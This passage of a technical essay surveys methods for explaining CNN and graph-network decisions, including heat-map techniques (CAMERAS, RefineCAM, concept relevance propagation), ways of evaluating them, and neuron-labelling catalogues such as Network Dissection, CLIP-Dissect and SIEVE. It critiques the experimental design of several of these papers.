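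Averaging has an advantage, though. Jalwana and colleagues warn that single gradients are so sensitive that a small change in an activation can greatly exaggerate its weight. Their method, CAMERAS, uses the last convolutional layer and gains detail by feeding the network enlarged copies of the image, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, because a larger image produces a larger grid of activations. It averages the activations and the gradients over the copies before multiplying the two averages position by position.

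Domeniconi and colleagues multiply whole heat maps instead. Their method, RefineCAM, takes a map from a shallow layer *l* and one from each of several deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and computes

$$L_l^{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'}$$

When the maps are multiplied, a pixel stays bright only if its value is high in every layer's map. If a background texture has a value of 0.9 in a shallow map and 0.1 in a deep map, the product is 0.09, while a pixel on the object with 0.9 in both keeps 0.81. The shallow map, with a grid of perhaps 56 by 56, supplies the detail, and the deep map suppresses areas unrelated to the class. But if the deep map misses part of the object, the product misses it too.

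They applied this to five kinds of heat map in four networks and scored the results with their own measure, ARCC. ARCC rose in 12 of 15 cases in the three convolutional networks, but in only one of five in Swin-Tiny, an image transformer. The baseline was always the unrefined map from the same shallow layer, so the experiment shows that deep layers can clean up a shallow map, but not whether the result is better than the last-layer map that most people would otherwise use. ARCC also gives higher scores to maps that highlight a small area, and multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to produce such maps.

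Other methods replace gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed. Relevance-CAM uses the resulting shares as channel weights. According to *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023), this makes erratic gradients less of a problem in shallow layers, whose maps contain finer information about the object but also more noise.

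Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and coauthors published in 2023, uses the same backward pass to separate the channels. It blocks the relevance that flows through all but one chosen channel in a layer, then continues back to the pixels to produce a heat map of that channel's part in the decision. In the two-channel example, it would give a map for each corner and that corner's share of the score. Achtibat and coauthors also choose example images for a channel by how much it contributed to the output, rather than by how active it was, as most catalogues do. This makes it easier to notice a channel that is very active on some images without affecting their labels.

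### Judging a heat map

Heat maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map for a real photograph is. In *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) compared maps with records of where people looked. One of their methods removes the need to choose a layer. It makes a map from each of the 16 residual blocks of ResNet-50, and a separately trained network then combines the 16 maps into one.

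Agreement with human attention is a doubtful standard, though, since a network may rely on something a person would ignore. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier could learn to rely on the cross. A heat map that highlighted the cross would then be correct, but it would score poorly on agreement with people, who would look at the tumour.

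A popular alternative, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the heat map and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues tested this metric with a map that has the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. The map contains no information about the image, but its score was comparable to those of real methods, presumably because a dimmed photograph is still easy to recognise.

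They also built images with known correct heat maps by placing small geometric shapes on backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. All six classes of shape used the same backgrounds, so a classifier could not use the backgrounds to tell the classes apart, and the correct heat map is the shape itself. Across ten methods for making heat maps, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the maps' true quality. The more reliable scores were calculated by removing pixels in order of importance and checking whether removing the supposedly important ones did more harm.

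### PCACE

A heat map adds up all the channels in a layer, so it doesn't show which ones to examine individually. In *PCACE*, Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) ask which layers and neurons "are worth our attention?" To answer this, they score each channel by how closely its whole grid of activations follows the class score.

They run several hundred images through the network and record the channel's grid and the class score *y* for each one. In the first layer of their digit classifier the grid is 26 by 26, which gives 676 numbers per image. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses these into fewer components *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ that retain as much of the variation as possible. An algorithm from 1985 called alternating conditional expectation (ACE) then looks for the functions θ and φ₁, …, φₚ that make the correlation as high as possible:

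$$\rho = \max_{\theta,\, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_p} \text{corr}\left(\theta(y),\ \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i(x_i)\right)$$

The channels with the highest absolute values come first. The functions can be curved, so the method also detects relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. For example, if a component is −1, 0 and 1 on three images and the class score is 1, 0 and 1, their ordinary correlation is zero, but the correlation between the squared component and the score is 1.

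For each digit in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Casacuberta and colleagues used 500 images to rank the channels in the first layer. Many of the top channels responded to the edges, corners and surroundings of the digit rather than to its strokes. The researchers call these "reverse channels". They were almost inactive when the researchers synthesised an image of a digit by adjusting the pixels to maximise its class score.

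They found a similar pattern in photographs. For the class "Egyptian cat" in ResNet-18, the second-ranked channel in the first layer was most active on objects next to the cat, and a channel that consistently highlighted the cat ranked last. They take this as evidence that channels encode more than the main object and that gradient-based methods often miss it.

This may be partly because Casacuberta and colleagues used images of only one class for each ranking. Suppose a channel responded in the same way to every cat and to nothing else. It would hardly vary among photographs of cats, so it would have almost no correlation with the cat score, even though it might be the reason the network recognises cats at all. The background does vary between cat photographs, so a channel that responds to it could correlate with the score. The ranking therefore shows which channels vary with the score from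 one cat to another, rather than which ones separate cats from dogs. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest using a mixture of classes as a possibility for future work.

Chance can also inflate the scores more than usual, because the method searches for the best combination of many components. Even the best linear combination of 50 components unrelated to the class score would reach a correlation of about 0.32 across 500 images. The highest scores in VGG-16 rose from less than 0.32 in the first layer to more than 0.65 in a late one, but early and late grids differ greatly in size, so the score expected by chance may differ too. Repeating the calculation with shuffled class scores would give each layer its own baseline.

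Casacuberta and colleagues also applied PCACE to a network that predicts air pollution from street photographs of London. The second-ranked channel in the first layer responded to trees, even very small ones, which they consider sensible because trees should help to predict pollution. But a channel in the first layer of ResNet-18 sees only 7 by 7 pixels, so it can't recognise a tree. It more likely responds to a texture or colour that leaves often have.

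PCACE measures association, so a channel's high rank doesn't show that the network relies on it. Removing the top-ranked channels would help test whether it does, and Casacuberta and colleagues name this as future work.

### Catalogues of units

Network Dissection, which David Bau and coauthors introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to label units automatically. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each channel, the method enlarges the grid of activations to the size of the image, keeps the area where activations exceed a threshold, and computes the IoU between that area and the area marked for each concept. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label. Labels are limited to the concepts marked in Broden, so a channel can't be labelled "whisker" if nobody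 has marked whiskers.

CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without needing marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and places an image close to phrases that fit it. CLIP-Dissect calculates how well each image in a dataset matches each word on a list, then gives each neuron the word whose match scores across the images most resemble the neuron's activations. Changing the vocabulary only requires a new list of words, but any errors CLIP makes in matching images to words carry over to the labels.

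Both methods always find a best label, even for a neuron that doesn't follow any concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by testing every label on new images. Its method, SIEVE, has three stages.

In the first, they discard neurons without a clear preference. They record each neuron's activations on a dataset and divide the 99th percentile by the median, with a threshold of 10. A neuron with a median of 0.4 and a 99th percentile of 6 has a ratio of 15, so they keep it. If its median were 2, the ratio would be 3 and they would discard it. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images with the highest activations.

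To propose concepts, they then crop each image to the region where the neuron is most active and group similar crops into clusters, since one neuron may respond to several things. They use CLIP to pick the two phrases that best fit each cluster's crops on average.

Finally, they give each phrase to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and run the new pictures through the network. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron's activation exceeds *T*, the level it reaches on only 1% of the original images:

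$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{number of generated images with activation above } T}{\text{number of generated images}}$$

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the proposed concepts were "small round beards", with an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98, so the second fits much better. Ji and colleagues average the rates of all the concepts, discard the concepts whose rates are below that average, and average the remaining rates.

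The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column shows how similar the labels for neurons in the network's last layer are to the correct ones, since each of those neurons stands for a known class.

| Method | Mean activation rate | Similarity to correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.01% | 0.707 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% | 0.787 |
| SIEVE without the final test | 72.87% | 0.766 |
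| SIEVE | 86.29% | 0.791 |

### Does SIEVE pass a test of its own making?

SIEVE discards concepts with low activation rates before the comparison of average activation rates, so its average was bound to rise. Suppose a method proposes ten concepts, five with a rate of 0.9 and five with a rate of 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Discarding the concepts below 0.6 raises the average to 0.9 without improving any of the labels.

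Without the final test, SIEVE's average is 72.87%, so the test accounts for 13 of the 28 percentage points by which SIEVE leads CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the other methods' concepts in the same way. If they didn't, comparing 72.87% with CLIP-Dissect's 57.91% is fairer, but it still favors SIEVE, which had already discarded the neurons that are hardest to describe. The fairest comparison would use the same neurons and the same filter for every method, and report how many labels survive.

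On the last layer, where the correct labels are known, the difference between the methods almost disappears. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.794 with the Broden vocabulary, slightly higher than SIEVE's best result with either vocabulary. SIEVE's final test did raise its similarity from 0.766 to 0.791, which suggests that the test removes some bad labels. This is useful for someone who would rather have a short list of reliable labels than a label for every neuron.

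The activation rate also doesn't show whether a description is too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrated with the neuron for pets. It measures only the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. The neuron for "curly dense coat", for example, might respond just as strongly to straight fur. One could check this by generating pictures of similar concepts that are not supposed to activate the neuron.

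The first filter also has drawbacks. A neuron that is active on more than half of the images has a high median, so it tends to fail the filter even if it follows a common concept perfectly. The ratio also depends only on activations, while a neuron's effect depends on how later computation uses its activation. The ratio therefore doesn't directly test Ji and colleagues' description of the discarded neurons as ones that may not help the network discriminate between classes.

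Apart from the comparison on the last layer, they concentrate on the penultimate layer because they think people are more likely to understand what its neurons respond to. They consider neurons closer to the input, which mostly respond to colours and textures, necessary for the network but not very helpful to a human reader. Concentrating on the penultimate layer leaves out most of the network, including places where something might go wrong. If a classifier recognises leopards by the texture of their fur, a catalogue of that layer might contain a neuron labelled "leopard" without showing how the network detects leopards. Such a catalogue would also omit the pollution network's supposed tree channel, which is in the first layer.

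Generated pictures also work less well for unusual data. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 84.40% on a network trained on ordinary scenes but 75.45% on one trained on satellite images, which look quite different from what the generator produces for the same phrases.

### Are interpretable units the important ones?

A catalogue would be a good guide to what the network does if the units that get a clear label were also the ones that matter most to the output. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is true in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*. They studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. A neuron in these networks has one activation for each node.

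They combined simple concepts such as "is carbon" and "is next to oxygen" into longer ones with "and", "or" and "not", and searched for the combination that best matched each neuron. A neuron's interpretability is the score of its best match, which is the IoU multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the concept. For example, a neuron with an IoU of 0.8 and 90% of its activation on the concept scores 0.72.

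To measure importance, they used the fact that the last layer is linear. Each neuron's activations over the graph combine into one number *n*, and the neuron adds *w*ᶜ*n* to the score of class *c*. Its importance is the variance of these contributions across the classes, averaged over all graphs:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Var}\left(w^1 n_G, \dots, w^r n_G\right)$$

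A neuron that adds 8 to one class and −2 to the other has a variance of 25, while one that adds 8 to both has a variance of zero and can't influence which class wins. In a network that sorts films into action and romance by who acted with whom, some neurons detected actors with very many connections. They would look like clear successes in a catalogue, but they raised the scores of both genres.

Xuanyuan and colleagues chose this measure over ablation because the networks contained many redundant neurons. A network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations had at least three neurons for the same group of atoms, NO₂.

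Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks on the molecules and ten on discussion threads from Reddit. In both cases, the most important neurons had an interpretability of around 0.5, in the middle of the scale, so they were harder to describe than the clearest neurons. But most neurons were near 0.5, so we would expect the most important ones to be there even if importance and interpretability were unrelated. The networks for film genres might have given a different result, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because nearly all of their neurons were easy to describe.

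The results therefore give no sign that interpretable neurons are less important, nor any reason to assume they are more important. Neurons with clearer labels did tend to be more closely related to prediction accuracy for the molecules, but only slightly for Reddit.

A neuron's label can reveal little about its effect. In the film network, one neuron responds to actors with at most seven connections and is a strong sign of an action film, while another responds to actors with at most five and is a strong sign of a romance. Their entries in a catalogue would be nearly identical, although they push the output in opposite directions.

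Training length also affects how interpretable the neurons are. Two of the molecule networks were equally accurate on new molecules, but the neurons of the one trained for 400 passes through the data were considerably harder to describe than those of the one trained for 100. A catalogue with many gaps may therefore reflect long training more than poor performance.

A catalogue could list each unit's effect next to its label. Ji and colleagues did this for one neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Ablating it lowered accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives, so its label and effect agree. They report a similar pattern in an image transformer, but a few chosen neurons can't show how often the two agree across a whole layer.
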